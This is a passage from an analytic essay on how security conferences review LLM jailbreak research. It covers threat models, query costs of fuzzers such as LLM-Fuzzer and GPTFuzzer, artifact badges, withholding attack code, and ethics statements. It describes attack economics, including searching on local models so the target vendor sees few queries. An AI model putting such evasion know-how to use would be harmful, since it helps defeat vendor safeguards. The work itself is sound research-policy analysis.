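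The figure of 225 queries is also for difficult requests, since the researchers had removed every request that an existing prompt could handle. When the *TurboFuzzLLM* researchers ran the older GPTFuzzer on unfiltered HarmBench requests, it needed about three queries per success on GPT-3.5. On GPT-4o it needed 73, and it succeeded on 28% of requests before the budget ran out. The number of queries per success for nominally the same attack thus varied by a factor of more than 70, depending on the requests and the target.

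The attacker could clearly afford the attack, since a success would have cost less than $5 even if the vendor had charged 100 times as much per token. The number of queries could be a much bigger problem. On a chat account limited to 50 messages a day, 225 queries would take four and a half days, and all 100 requests would take about 15 months. A developer's account normally allows far more, but the vendor can see hundreds of similar attempts from one customer and close the account.

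### Cases that strain the idea

Rate limits and bans affected one of these experiments. Deng and colleagues left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of their initial study partly because repeated failures led to account suspension. They later ran a small test with 20 prompts and 20 questions, and succeeded in 6.45% of queries. A real attacker would face the same suspensions, so Ernie's account system was arguably one of its more effective defences, but an attack success rate doesn't measure it.

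An attacker can avoid sending most queries to the target by searching for jailbreaks on other models. In the transfer experiment in *LLM-Fuzzer*, two of the three models used for the search were small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware. The vendors of the 12 other models would have seen at most five prompts per request. A single figure for "queries" therefore combines a large budget for private experiments, limited only by the attacker's computing power, with a small one for the real target.

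Another difficulty is that the attacker is also the customer. In most computer security, the attacker breaks into something that belongs to someone else, whereas a jailbreaker sends text to a service they are allowed to use and receives text in return. The victim might be a third party whom the text helps to harm or a company embarrassed by its chatbot's output, or there might be no victim.

Most of these papers avoid the issue by using the vendor's usage policy to define an attack. Deng and colleagues compared four vendors' policies and kept the four categories that all of them prohibited: illegal activity, harmful or abusive content, violations of privacy, and adult content. This is a sensible way to compare services, but it treats an adult who obtains legal pornography the same as a person who obtains help with a robbery. The policies also didn't reliably match what the models refused.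 OpenAI prohibited political campaigning at the time, but its models answered the researchers' questions about it without a jailbreak.

Sometimes the attacker could get the same content more easily elsewhere. The sample attack that Deng and colleagues print in their paper asks for the name of a famous pornographic website, which any search engine would supply. Such a trivial request is a reasonable choice because it let the researchers show that the moderator had failed without publishing anything dangerous. But it doesn't show that anyone would bother with the attack. That depends on what else the method can extract and whether that material is hard to find by other means.

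Open models raise a similar doubt. Anyone who has downloaded Llama 2 can retrain it to stop refusing, so a person who sends it hundreds of black-box queries is an unlikely attacker. The experiments on Llama 2 are easier to defend as practice for attacks on hosted models, or as a test for companies that build a public chatbot on top of it. In the second case, the attacker has only black-box access because the weights are on the company's server. Yu and colleagues specify neither situation.

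### Are threat models boilerplate?

A sceptic could say that the threat-model requirement only adds a paragraph. Almost any jailbreak paper can truthfully cover all four elements by stating that a malicious user with black-box access wants harmful content, that the attack works on several models and that it takes few resources. Such a statement commits the authors to very little. *AutoDAN*'s paragraph shows how easily a threat model can turn into a task description, and the same could happen at USENIX Security.

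A fair test of a paper's attacker description is to replace the stated attacker with a different one and ask whether any experiment would have to change. *LLM-Fuzzer* does badly on this test. Its red team could become a malicious user, or the reverse, and every experiment would still make sense. *MASTERKEY* does better, at least for the threat surface. Without the moderator, the researchers would have had no reason to run timing experiments or train a model to write prompts that avoid it. *Tree of Attacks* also passes, because an attacker with unlimited queries would not need to discard weak prompts before sending them.

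In two of these four papers, one from a security conference and one from a machine-learning conference, an idea about the attacker's situation shaped the work. Only *AutoDAN* explicitly labels a threat model, and there it made the least difference. Measuring the norm by counting headings would therefore rank the papers in almost exactly the wrong order.

The reviewers who accepted *LLM-Fuzzer* and *MASTERKEY* evidently didn't require a separate threat model section. Reviewers may have become stricter since then. The IEEE committee member who blogged about the 2026 reviews listed an undefined threat model among the common reasons for rejecting vulnerability papers. If the newer rules change jailbreak research, the most likely cause is the CCS requirement that the evaluation match the threat model. Authors who define the attacker as a chat user with one account would have to test what that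 person could do before the vendor closed the account.

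## Artifact evaluation and the release of attack code

A reader can assess a threat model from the paper alone, but has to run the attack to check its success rate. That requires the fuzzer's code, its seeds, the harmful requests, the judge, and often a paid account with the vendor. Each security conference has an artifact evaluation committee, separate from the reviewers, that examines such material and awards badges to artifacts that pass.

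### What the badges certify

The conferences use almost the same three badges. Their definitions are on secartifacts, a website that documents artifact evaluation at security conferences.

The Available badge means anyone can download the artifact from a permanent public archive. According to secartifacts' *Badges*, the USENIX version has no requirements for functionality, correctness or documentation.

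For the Functional badge, the committee checks that the artifact is adequately documented, includes the key components described in the paper, and runs. The IEEE symposium's version, in secartifacts' *Badges*, also requires the artifact to work on machines other than the authors'. A fuzzer could qualify even if it found far fewer jailbreaks than the paper reports.

Only the Reproduced badge covers the results. The committee must use the artifact to obtain the paper's main results "within an allowed tolerance", but the definition doesn't specify a number. Jailbreak papers need a fairly generous tolerance because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose an attack has an independent 90% chance of working on each of 100 requests. The standard deviation of the measured success rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so a rerun would usually land between 84%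 and 96%. A committee that measured 85% would have little reason to doubt the paper. The IEEE symposium also allows scaled-down versions of long experiments, which helps with a fuzzer that needs 50,000 queries, but smaller tests are noisier. With 25 requests, the standard deviation doubles to 6 points.

A paper can earn a Reproduced badge even if its judge is too lenient, because a committee that runs the same judge will get about the same inflated success rate.

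The badge also doesn't mean that other researchers can easily build on the work. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 artifacts with this badge from two smaller conferences, PETS and ACSAC. The Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California published an article on the problem, titled *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*.

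### From submission to badge

The USENIX procedure for 2026 is the most demanding of the four. In the first cycle it went as follows:

1. By 26 August 2025, authors submitted the paper with an anonymous link to the artifact. An "Open Science" appendix listed each component, and reviewers could use the artifact when they assessed the paper.
2. On 4 December, authors learned whether the committee had conditionally accepted the paper. Most then had a week to put the artifact, now under their own names, in a permanent archive such as Zenodo.
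3. The artifact committee compared the archived version with the original submission and with what the authors had promised to release. It announced its decisions on 13 January 2026. A paper that failed lost its acceptance.
4. Authors who wanted the other two badges applied by 29 January, with an appendix linking the paper's main claims to experiments. At least two committee members tried each artifact and discussed problems with the authors for about four weeks. The results came out on 11 March.

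The first three steps are compulsory unless the authors have a good reason to withhold the artifact. The fourth is optional and collaborative. According to secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, the committee works with authors to improve the artifact during the discussion, so a badge may mean that the code worked after several repairs.

Most authors who apply for a badge get it. At NDSS 2025, the committee awarded the Reproduced badge to 90% of the artifacts whose authors requested it, according to secartifacts' *Results*. If a paper lacks the badge, its authors most likely never applied.

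### Who requires artifacts

| Conference | Rule on artifacts | If authors withhold them |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Required at submission | Reviewers must accept the reason |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Required within three days of submission, where possible | Authors must explain in the appendix |
| CCS 2026 | Required if the contribution depends on them, with three days' grace in the second cycle | Reviewers judge the reason and may reject the paper |
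| NDSS 2027 | Optional, after acceptance | No badge |
| IEEE symposium 2026 | Optional, after acceptance, but "strongly encouraged" | No badge, or fewer badges |

The 2027 USENIX call uses softer wording and "encourages" authors to release artifacts, but it still requires the appendix and still makes acceptance depend on publishing any submitted artifact that can be made public. ACM CCS is stricter about links to missing artifacts. In its second 2026 cycle, the chairs could reject a paper without review if the promised artifact was missing when the grace period ended, or if the authors changed it afterwards.

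Voluntary evaluation has also become more common. The NDSS committee evaluated 38 artifacts in 2024, 63 in 2025 and 114 in 2026, although the conference also grew. The 2027 process includes a "kick-the-tires" stage of about two weeks, in which committee members raise preliminary questions before the full evaluation.

The machine-learning and language-processing conferences ask about code but generally don't have anyone run it. On the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether they provide open access to their data and code, and they may answer no if they give a reason. The organisers tell reviewers not to reject a paper solely for answering no, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark. ICML encourages authors to submit code, and ICLR encourages a short statement on reproducibility. The Responsible NLP checklist, which authors complete for ACL Rolling Review,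 covers the licences, intended use and documentation of artifacts but doesn't require authors to release them.

NeurIPS and USENIX Security both require authors who keep an attack private to give a reason, but at USENIX Security the reason must satisfy the reviewers. The NeurIPS checklist also asks authors to describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, which none of the three artifact badge definitions covers.

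### The exception for attack methods

For reviewers, the best artifact for a jailbreak paper is a working program with all its prompts, but this is also the most useful version for someone who wants to misuse the attack. Software exploits present the same conflict, but the vendor can usually issue a patch, after which publishing the exploit does less harm. With jailbreaks, there is rarely such a clear point after which publication becomes less harmful.

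All the calls that require artifacts make an exception for attacks that would be dangerous to release early. For 2026, USENIX lets authors withhold material "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed". ACM CCS refers to "deployment risks if adversarial methods are released prematurely". Both exceptions are written as delays, but it is hard to say when the delay should end for a jailbreak. A vendor might block the specific prompts in a paper within a week and still be vulnerable to the fuzzer that found them. If the target is an open model, people who have already downloaded it can keep using the old version, so a defence may never reach them and the exception, read strictly, would last indefinitely.

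In its 2027 call, USENIX drops the time limit and accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to publish an artifact. It still asks authors to submit the artifact to reviewers, if at all possible, and to mark the parts that will stay private. This seems like an improvement because it separates the decision to publish code from the decision to show it to reviewers. Danger to the public is a poor reason for hiding code from a few reviewers who must keep it confidential.

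At USENIX Security 2026, reviewers decide whether the authors' reason for withholding an artifact is good enough. If they decide it isn't, the authors must share the artifact or the paper won't be published. At CCS, if an artifact is missing without a convincing justification, reviewers may conclude that they can't evaluate the contribution. Reviewers at both conferences want to see the artifact, which may make them sceptical of reasons for withholding it. They may not be best placed to estimate how much harm a fuzzer could do, and neither call for papers gives them a standard for doing so.

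### Releasing part of an artifact

USENIX expects authors to release whatever is safe, even if some components must stay private. CCS suggests "partial, synthetic, or redacted artifacts" that still let reviewers assess the method.

A jailbreak fuzzer divides into the search program, the prompts it found and the replies it obtained. Withholding the successful prompts stops people who would only copy and paste them, as most jailbreakers seemed to do in 2023. It does little to stop someone who can run the program, since the reusable prompt in *LLM-Fuzzer* cost roughly $11 in queries to find. Withholding the program hinders misuse more, but then other researchers can test only the prompts and not the search, which is usually the paper's main contribution. The replies are the easiest part to redact, though without them nobody can check the judge's verdicts on the original run.

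One reasonable compromise is to publish the program with mild test requests and keep the strongest prompts and the replies private. Reviewers could then confirm that the search works, and the authors would not have to distribute a collection of tested attacks. However, reviewers could not verify the reported success rate on seriously harmful requests unless they also saw the private material.

For sensitive parts of an artifact, USENIX recommends archives such as Zenodo that can store files permanently but require readers to request access. Authors may keep two repositories, one open and one restricted. USENIX will withdraw a paper's acceptance if its authors use restricted access to hide harmless files. USENIX does not explain in the call how authors should decide who gets access. A request from a student with a free email address is harder to judge than one from a known professor, and the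 author who handles requests may have changed jobs by the time one arrives.

The rules on badges also differ for private artifacts. At USENIX Security, authors who cannot release an artifact can still apply for the Functional and Reproduced badges. IEEE S&P allows delayed release, for example while an exploit is under embargo, but its committee won't evaluate proprietary artifacts that will never become public. Individual parts can stay private, although according to another IEEE S&P page, the committee may refuse badges if the public version is "no longer meaningful in isolation".

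NDSS has awarded badges to papers without public release of their artifacts. *YuraScanner*, a web-scanning tool built on a language model, holds the Functional and Reproduced badges for 2025 but not the Available badge. A jailbreak paper could presumably earn the same two badges at NDSS, giving readers independent evidence that the attack works without releasing it.

The Available badge requires artifacts to be stored permanently in a public archive, and archives typically keep old versions accessible after authors upload new ones. This is good for reproducibility, but it means authors can't easily withdraw a prompt that turns out to be more dangerous than they thought.

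### What the jailbreak papers released

*LLM-Fuzzer*, *MASTERKEY* and *PAPILLON* are the main fuzzing or fuzzer-like papers from these conferences. For comparison, the table also includes four more recent papers on attacking language models. *NeuroStrike* attacks the neurons of models trained to refuse harmful requests, *SoK* compares existing jailbreaks, and the other two are *MetaBreak* and *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*.

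| Paper | Conference | Release or evaluation | Badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Fuzzer* | USENIX Security 2024 | Code on GitHub | Unclear |
| *MASTERKEY* | NDSS 2024 | Not among the evaluated artifacts | None |
| *PAPILLON* | USENIX Security 2025 | Open download on Zenodo | At least Available |
| *NeuroStrike* | NDSS 2026 | Public artifact | All three |
| *A Causal Perspective* | NDSS 2026 | Not among the evaluated artifacts | None |
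| *SoK* | IEEE symposium 2026 | Public artifact | All three |
| *MetaBreak* | IEEE symposium 2026 | Not among the evaluated artifacts | None |

Yu and colleagues promised to open-source *LLM-Fuzzer* so that developers could test their own models, and the paper links to a public repository. A GitHub link would no longer be enough under USENIX's 2026 rules, which require an archive that guarantees permanent access. Gong and colleagues put *PAPILLON* in such an archive. According to secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, USENIX had made the availability check compulsory for accepted papers the year it accepted *PAPILLON*, so the paper should hold at least the first badge.

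*MASTERKEY* does not appear in secartifacts' *Results* for NDSS 2024. Evaluation there was voluntary, so its absence doesn't show that the committee found a problem or that the researchers shared nothing by other means. The same applies to *A Causal Perspective*, which is missing from the *Results* for NDSS 2026, and to *MetaBreak*, which is missing from those for the 2026 IEEE symposium.

Results were mixed at the three conferences with voluntary or partly voluntary schemes, and seven papers are too few to support a rate. But the two papers with all three badges show that artifact committees can handle this kind of work. *NeuroStrike* had an advantage because an attack on neurons requires a model whose weights are available, and the committee can download the same weights. *SoK*, by contrast, included hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic in its tests, so dependence on a vendor's servers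 evidently doesn't rule out a Reproduced badge, though the committee may have checked only a sample of the results.

Open code has helped later research. *TurboFuzzLLM* reran GPTFuzzer on new requests and built on it, which would have been difficult from a paper's description alone. The resulting fuzzer is also a stronger attack than GPTFuzzer, so releasing the code helped to improve attacks as well as measurement.

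### Counting the 2026 USENIX results

The first cycle of USENIX Security 2026 is the earliest test of the rule that artifacts must accompany submissions. For this count, a jailbreak paper is one whose title refers to jailbreaking a language model, and it counts once under every badge it holds. Of the papers that secartifacts' *Results* listed in early June 2026, before the second cycle's decisions, two qualify:

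- Available: 2
- Functional: 0
- Reproduced: 0

Of the two papers, *JailbreakScope* and *Sirens' Whisper*, only the second presents a new attack, which uses near-ultrasonic sound against models that take spoken input. *JailbreakScope*, from Zhejiang University, studies why jailbreaks work. It examines five models under seven existing jailbreak strategies, according to USENIX's list of accepted papers.

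The rule excludes *Jailbreaking the AMD Secure Processor*, which is about hardware, and *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, whose title doesn't mention jailbreaks. Including the second paper would raise the totals to three Available and one Functional. A title search will also miss any paper that studies jailbreaks under another name.

Two jailbreak papers without a Functional badge are too few to show that jailbreak researchers avoid the harder badges. *USENIX Security*, a page of artifact statistics, listed 149 artifacts for 2026 by April. All had the Available badge, but only 51 (34%) had the Functional badge and 44 (30%) the Reproduced badge. If each paper had an independent 34% chance of a Functional badge, two papers would both lack it 44% of the time (0.66 × 0.66).

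In 2025, 204 of 394 artifacts (52%) were Functional and 150 (38%) were Reproduced. Compulsory release has therefore made all artifacts available, but most authors still do not have their results checked. This is a problem for jailbreak papers, because an attack can be public when nobody on the artifact committee has confirmed that it works as reported.

### When the target has been retired

Vendors regularly withdraw old versions of their models. In *LLM-Fuzzer*, Yu and colleagues describe a prompt that worked on one version of GPT-3.5 and failed on its replacement. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions.

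A paper submitted in August might report a 90% success rate against a hosted model that the vendor retires in December. When the artifact committee starts work in February, every query would return an error even though the code is correct.

The Available badge is unaffected because the files are still there. The paper could probably earn Functional as well, since the committee can run the program against a newer model. Reproduced is much harder to earn. If the attack succeeds on only 20% of requests against the newer model, the vendor may have improved its defences, or the original 90% may have been wrong. The committee can't tell which from the new figure.

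The authors could supply the old model's saved replies. The committee could then run the judge on them to confirm that it approved 90%, but would have to trust that the replies were genuine and complete. The replies might also contain the harmful material that the authors had good reason to withhold. The authors could instead repeat the experiment on an open model, which the committee can check properly. This supports a claim that the search method works in general, but leaves the claim about the commercial product untested.

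If the vendor had retired the model in April, after the badge decisions, the same paper could have kept all three badges indefinitely. The organisers already tolerate something similar in their instructions, which let authors submit a live web service as an artifact if it is available during the evaluation. A Reproduced badge on an attack against a hosted model is best read as a dated test result, and it would be more informative if it included the model version and the month the committee ran the attack.

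ISI reports that Jelena Mirkovic and David Balenson have proposed "living artifacts" as a way to keep security research useful long after publication. A fuzzer fits this idea better than a list of prompts because someone can run it against each new model. *SoK* did roughly this with the GPTFuzzer method.

USENIX Security invited replication papers for 2026, including ones that investigate why an earlier result no longer holds, but has dropped the category for 2027. A researcher who wants to rerun old fuzzers on current models can still submit a systematisation paper there, but that requires a much broader analysis. CCS accepts neither surveys nor systematisation papers, so a similar study would have to qualify as a new contribution.

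## Ethics statements and ethics committees

An artifact committee checks whether an attack runs, not whether the researchers should have built it, tried it on a company's product or published it. A university review board may consider those questions when it reviews the plan before the experiments begin, the authors may address them in an ethics statement, and a conference ethics committee may consider them if a reviewer flags the submission. The security conferences now state explicitly that a review board's approval is not enough, though authors sometimes assume it is.

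### Why a review board is not enough

Review boards protect people who take part in research. According to *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), government-funded research on human subjects in the United States needs a board's approval, while in other countries there may be no board or researchers may decide whether to consult one. A jailbreak experiment often has no participants, since one program sends text to a chatbot and another judges the reply. A board could reasonably decline to review it, even though the resulting prompt might help someone hurt people outside the study.

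The best-known failure of this arrangement involved Linux, the open-source operating system. Researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code changes, without asking the maintainers first, to see whether they would let security holes through. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper, usually known as "hypocrite commits", for 2021. During peer review, the researchers had followed advice to contact their ethics board, which ruled that the work did not involve human subjects, even though volunteers had unknowingly spent time checking the flawed code. The researchers withdrew the paper after a public outcry.

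USENIX tells authors in its 2026 guidelines that an ethics review board's approval cannot replace their own analysis, because boards are not expected to understand security research well. ACM CCS considers approval neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient, so authors in countries with few review boards can still make an ethical case for their work.

### The Menlo Report

For general principles, USENIX, NDSS and the IEEE symposium have all referred authors to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the Belmont Report, an older American guide to biomedical research, to computing. It followed arguments among network researchers over botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and whether a researcher may infiltrate one. It has four principles:

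- **Respect for persons:** obtain informed consent and protect vulnerable people.
- **Beneficence:** weigh the likely harms against the benefits, and reduce the harms.
- **Justice:** share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.
- **Respect for law and public interest:** obey the law, and be open and accountable about the work.

Consent is hard to apply to jailbreak research because nobody can identify in advance the people a misused prompt would hurt. Most of the argument is therefore about beneficence, particularly whether getting fixes sooner justifies the help that publication gives attackers.

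Security papers seem to be weakest on balancing harms and benefits. Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers that the four security conferences published in 2024, and coded by hand whether each discussed ethics and which Menlo principles it touched on. The papers that discussed ethics concentrated on board approval, the protection of participants and responsible disclosure, with little about balancing harms and benefits. It is easier to report a board's approval or an email to a vendor than to defend a judgment that publication does more good than harm. The researchers also interviewed 24 people in the field, who strongly wanted to do ethical research but differed in their values, frameworks and decisions.

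The Menlo Report may not help much with that judgment. Some researchers don't find it very "actionable", and the Department of Homeland Security has since archived it without replacing it.

### How the conference committees work

*Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues presented at CCS in November 2026, gives the most detailed account of the committees. They analysed 99 calls for papers, 12 messages from USENIX chairs and 37 review forms from the four security conferences. They also interviewed ten junior researchers and ten senior ones, most of whom had chaired a program or ethics committee. They then searched the conferences' papers from 2000 to 2024 for vocabulary related to ethics and found it in 22.3% of papers from 2024, ranging from 16.5% at CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. The search didn't measure the quality of a discussion, but more than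 three-quarters of that year's papers apparently didn't discuss ethics.

USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in its 2013 call for papers, in a single sentence. NDSS followed in 2015, and CCS and the IEEE symposium in 2017. USENIX Security and the IEEE symposium set up ethics committees in 2022, the year after the Linux controversy. Nine of the 20 interviewees brought up the Linux paper when explaining why ethics rules had become more formal, but it probably explains the timing of the change better than the need for it. One senior researcher called the paper only "a catalyst" and gave more weight to a wider change in social attitudes. Others pointed to the growth of the conferences. A program committee that fits in one room can discuss the ethics of every paper, but submissions have more than doubled since 2020.

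A typical case starts when a reviewer flags a paper. One or two members of the ethics committee read it, send the authors questions through the submission website and make a recommendation. The committee cannot reject the paper, because the program chairs make the final decision. Most committee members are security researchers, though in 2025 USENIX Security added philosophers and paired them with technical members.

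Chairs have occasionally published a disputed paper with a statement about its ethics on the first page. Some interviewees saw this as a useful warning to other researchers, while others thought it set a bad precedent. The statement would also have little effect if many people had already read about a jailbreak in a preprint, which doesn't carry the statement.

The committees depend heavily on reviewers to notice problems. A reviewer focused on a fuzzer's search algorithm may not ask who read thousands of harmful replies to check the judge. One interviewee proposed that committees also examine a random sample of papers. Decisions can also be inconsistent. A second interviewee had seen one of the four conferences accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds.

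The larger limitation is that a committee sees a jailbreak paper only after the researchers have sent the queries and read the replies, so the committee can influence only what they publish. Junior interviewees wanted advice earlier, but at least four senior ones thought the committees were too busy to give it. Two senior interviewees said a previous advice service had closed because few people used it.

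### Four years of rules at USENIX Security

In 2024, authors decided whether to discuss ethics, unless a reviewer asked them to. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) required every submission to the 2025 symposium to discuss ethics, even if its authors thought the subject did not apply. The organisers said reviewers needed this discussion because they had to evaluate the ethics of every submission. Authors got one extra page for this discussion and their open-science statement, and had to attest that they had considered the ethics of their work. They did not have to follow the accompanying USENIX guidelines precisely.

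An interviewee in the study by Hantke and colleagues gave another reason for covering every paper. The interviewee said the worst problems come from authors who don't realise that ethics is relevant to their work. A voluntary rule is least likely to reach them.

The new rule caught many authors by surprise. Hantke and colleagues report that the symposium rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, primarily because of missing ethics sections. According to slides from CSET, a workshop on security experiments, the chairs reported 245 administrative rejections in the first cycle and 105 in the second, for policy violations of every kind, out of 2,385 submissions in all. If 245 was more than 20% of the first cycle, that cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions and the second had more than 1,160, so the second cycle's rejection rate was about 9% at most. Authors evidently learned quickly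 to comply, though this doesn't show that they wrote good ethics sections.

USENIX made its requirements stricter for 2026. Every paper needed an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations", and the chairs could desk-reject a paper if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named. The appendix had to contain a stakeholder-based analysis, which considers everyone the research might affect, unless the authors justified a different approach.

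USENIX (2026) then made the previously required appendix voluntary for 2027, though "strongly encouraged", in a call dated 7 July 2026. Reviewers still evaluate ethics, and they can ask authors for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX does not explain the change directly in the call, but it expects most papers to use established methods and "require limited ethical analysis", and it wants authors and reviewers to focus their effort on new or substantial risks.

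The voluntary rule may be a response to complaints. One program chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the desk rejections. Six interviewees thought that some work, such as cryptography or analysing code on the researcher's own machine, needed no detailed discussion of ethics. This is reasonable for a mathematical proof but less convincing for jailbreaks, where authors could skip the analysis by calling fuzzing an established method, even if their particular attack creates a new risk. The rule again relies on authors to recognise the problem.

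### Current rules at the security conferences

| Conference | What authors must write | Who examines ethics |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Nothing, but an appendix is strongly encouraged | Reviewers and chairs |
| CCS 2026 | An appendix if the work raises potential ethical concerns | Reviewers and track chairs |
| NDSS 2027 | Nothing, but a section is allowed | Reviewers, then an Ethics Review Board for flagged papers |
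| IEEE symposium 2027 | An entry on the registration form, and a section in the final version | Reviewers, then a research ethics committee for flagged papers |

CCS requires the appendix for "real-world vulnerability analysis", among other kinds of work, and tells authors to include one if in doubt. A paper that attacks a commercial chatbot should therefore have one, whether or not its authors consider a jailbreak a vulnerability. CCS also follows the USENIX guidelines for 2026, so the stakeholder analysis remained its standard while USENIX prepared to make its own appendix voluntary.

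The NDSS Symposium lets authors omit the ethics section if they see no ethical issue, but it can reject a paper "regardless of scientific merit" if they fail to address a concern. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy lets authors enter "None" on the form, though it expects this to be rare and encourages them to explain how they reached that conclusion. It also expects anyone who develops a new mode of attack to discuss how others could use it for harm, which applies to a jailbreak fuzzer.

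### The machine-learning and language-processing counterparts

NeurIPS went through a similar cycle earlier, requiring a broader impact statement in every paper in 2020 and replacing that requirement the following year with its checklist, which also covers compliance with the conference's code of ethics. Reviewers can flag a paper for separate ethics reviewers, who advise the chairs.

ICML supplies a stock sentence for the impact statement that authors can use if they have nothing specific to discuss. ICLR authors must acknowledge a code of ethics, even if they skip the optional ethics statement. The ACL Rolling Review checklist covers the instructions, payment and consent of human annotators, and the service can send flagged papers to ethics reviewers.

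Security and machine-learning conferences have fairly similar ethics procedures. Both NeurIPS and NDSS can send a jailbreak paper to an ethics specialist, and the ACL checklist is more specific about annotators than the NDSS call is. The clearest difference was that the 2026 USENIX appendix required authors to defend both the decision to do the research and the decision to publish it, which a checklist does not require.

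### A stakeholder analysis for an invented paper

Under the 2026 USENIX guidelines, authors identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, including companies and the research team. They describe the possible impacts, whether tangible harms or violations of rights. They then explain what they did to reduce the harms, which harms remain, and why they went ahead.

Suppose a university group builds a jailbreak fuzzer and tests it on one hosted chatbot and one open model. It sends 40,000 queries to the hosted chatbot. To check the judge, students in the group plan to read 3,000 replies, some of which describe violence or abuse in detail. The analysis might begin like this:

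| Stakeholder | Possible harm | Mitigation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's users | The vendor reacts with a filter that also blocks legitimate questions | Send the vendor examples of harmless questions to allow | The filter may still block too much |
| The vendor | Computing costs, staff time spent on alerts, bad publicity | Pay for access, limit the query rate, tell the vendor | Some bad publicity, and perhaps a breach of its terms |
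| The students who read replies | Distress | Read fewer replies, allow anyone to stop, offer support | Some exposure to harmful text |
| Third parties | Someone uses a jailbreak to harm them | Withhold working prompts, use no real people's names in requests | Others may recreate the attack |
| Companies that deploy the open model | Their products remain open to attack | Publish a defence they can install | Many will never hear of it |

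The students are the easiest group to protect if someone thinks of them early enough. If two students each spend one minute on every reply, reading all 3,000 takes 100 hours and reading a random sample of 300 takes ten. If the judge is right about 90% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or 1.7 percentage points, with the sample, and about 0.5 points with all 3,000. Few papers need the extra precision enough to justify another 90 hours of reading harmful text.

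Letting students stop may not be enough, because a student whose degree depends on the paper may not feel free to refuse. USENIX expects authors to account for such differences in power within the team.

The companies that deploy the open model present a harder problem, because they have to install any defence themselves and the researchers can't contact all of them privately. Publication may be the only way to warn them, but it will also inform attackers. To weigh the two, the researchers have to guess how many companies will act on the warning and how many people will misuse the method. USENIX tells authors to state and justify such assumptions.

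A rights-based analysis could lead to a different conclusion. Third parties never agreed to bear any risk, so one could object to releasing the program even if the expected benefits exceed the harms. When two approaches conflict like this, the guidelines require authors to explain which they followed and why.

Authors might also argue that similar fuzzers are already public, so one more adds little danger. This is partly persuasive, but it also weakens the case for publication, because defenders gain little from a new fuzzer if it finds nothing that the old ones miss. USENIX doesn't accept the simpler argument that earlier papers did the same thing, because the balance of harms and benefits may have changed.

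A defensible decision here would be to publish the method, the success rates and a defence, but not the working prompts. Whether to release the program too would depend on how much it improves on what attackers already have.

### A real analysis by the same steps

In *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply part of this procedure to four papers from their own lab. One presents EmNetTest, a tool that systematically looks for flaws in the software that connects small devices to a network. Attackers can use the tool too, so the paper raises the same problem as a fuzzer, although it isn't about jailbreaks.

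Their thorough list of stakeholders includes the software's maintainers, the research team, attackers, companies that build the software into products, those products' users, and the wider public. They then describe two risks: attackers might exploit the reported flaws before anyone fixes them, and might use the tool to find flaws in other software.

The analysis doesn't cover mitigations or the decision to publish. Davis and colleagues say they are demonstrating only how to identify stakeholders, so the omission is consistent with their aim, but the analysis would have been incomplete as a USENIX appendix for 2026. Readers learn that attackers could reuse the tool, but not why releasing it was still the right choice, which is the main thing an ethics statement for a jailbreak fuzzer has to explain.

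The guide also shows how easily this kind of writing becomes boilerplate. Its next example, a study of ways to verify embedded operating systems, repeats both risks in the same words. The descriptions of affected companies and users still refer to network software, apparently left over from the previous example. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT wrote much of the first draft. Similar mistakes can certainly appear in an appendix that someone finishes on the night of the deadline.

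### Boilerplate or better decisions?

In interviews by Hantke and colleagues, two junior researchers said they had copied text from other papers or used language models to write their ethics sections. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. The interviewees had volunteered for a study of research ethics, so they probably care about the subject more than most authors do, and copying may well be more common among other authors.

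In the same interviews, more than half of the participants said that writing ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One said of USENIX Security 2025, "I thought more about ethics than I did for any other conference", and now starts from that analysis when writing new papers.

An ethics statement is evidence of reflection, which may or may not lead to a different experiment. Authors who first read the call for papers a month before the deadline can still withhold a prompt, but their students have already read the harmful replies. A required statement is more likely to affect the next project, because the authors will know in advance that they must explain how they protected the annotators.

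Davis and colleagues worry that rules discouraging research on attacks could leave defenders further behind, because criminals and hostile governments have no ethics committees. There is little sign that the rules have discouraged jailbreak research. *PAPILLON* appeared at USENIX Security in the first year of the requirement, and at least two jailbreak papers were accepted in the first cycle under the stricter rules for 2026. However, nobody has counted the projects that researchers abandoned or sent elsewhere.

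Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping ethics sections mandatory, with clearly defined exceptions. Authors would answer four short questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed, and could use the answers to certify that their paper needs no further discussion. This seems better than either of the recent USENIX rules, because a cryptographer could finish in a few minutes, while a researcher who built a jailbreak fuzzer would struggle to honestly claim an exemption.

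The 2027 rule makes the appendix voluntary again, and USENIX plans to post the first papers accepted under it after 14 January 2027. If jailbreak authors still explain whom their attack could hurt and why they published it, two years of compulsory statements may have created a habit. If most of them leave this out, the earlier statements were probably written to satisfy the rule.

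## Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability that must be reported

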